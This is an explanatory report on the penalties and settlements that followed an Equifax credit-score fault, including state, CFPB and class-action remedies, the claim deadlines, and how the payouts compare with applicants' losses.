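In its signed settlement, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2024) asserted that Equifax had broken its duty to follow "reasonable procedures" to make its reports as accurate as possible. New York's $725,000 settlement covers penalties and restitution, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025). The restitution goes to people who had bought their own scores from Equifax during the fault, of whom there were only dozens, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*. New York also required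 Equifax to review its customers' error reports at least once a week, which gives a lender that reports a suspicious score a better chance of getting someone's attention.

The $15 million federal penalty covered much more than the scoring fault. CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* also lists failures to investigate disputes properly, to keep deleted errors from reappearing and to block information that resulted from identity theft. The CFPB did not say how much of the penalty was for the scores, and it ordered no compensation for the people affected. It barred Equifax from using the penalty to reduce what it might owe in consumers' lawsuits.

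The class settlement is the first remedy to pay affected applicants directly on a large scale, but as of early December 2026 nobody has received any money. A judge gave it preliminary approval on 17 August and will consider final approval on 22 January 2027. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax credit score settlement claims are due Dec. 28* reports that the deadline to opt out or object passed on 27 November. Class members who don't file a claim by 28 December will get nothing, but will still lose the right to sue Equifax over the fault if the settlement becomes final. Equifax denies breaking the law.

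The plaintiffs' lawyers estimate payments of $95 to $280 per claim. They plan to request up to $33.3 million in fees and $500,000 in expenses, according to El Cronista's *You could get $95 to $280 from Equifax's $100M settlement*. That would leave about $66 million before administrative costs, so the lawyers are assuming that only about 6% to 17% of the roughly four million class members will claim. If all of them did, each would get less than $17.

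Every valid claim receives the same payment, so someone whose score moved by one point, or even rose, will get as much as someone who couldn't get a car loan. This avoids proving what each lender would have done four years ago, but it compensates the worst affected people poorly. Even at $280, the woman with the car loan would recover less than half of her $578.

Equifax is paying most of the publicly known cost, about $116 million in penalties and settlements plus whatever it reimbursed. The terms of its offer suggest that lenders paid for their own reviews and absorbed any losses on loans they made because a score was too high. Applicants whose lenders did nothing have borne their own losses since 2022.
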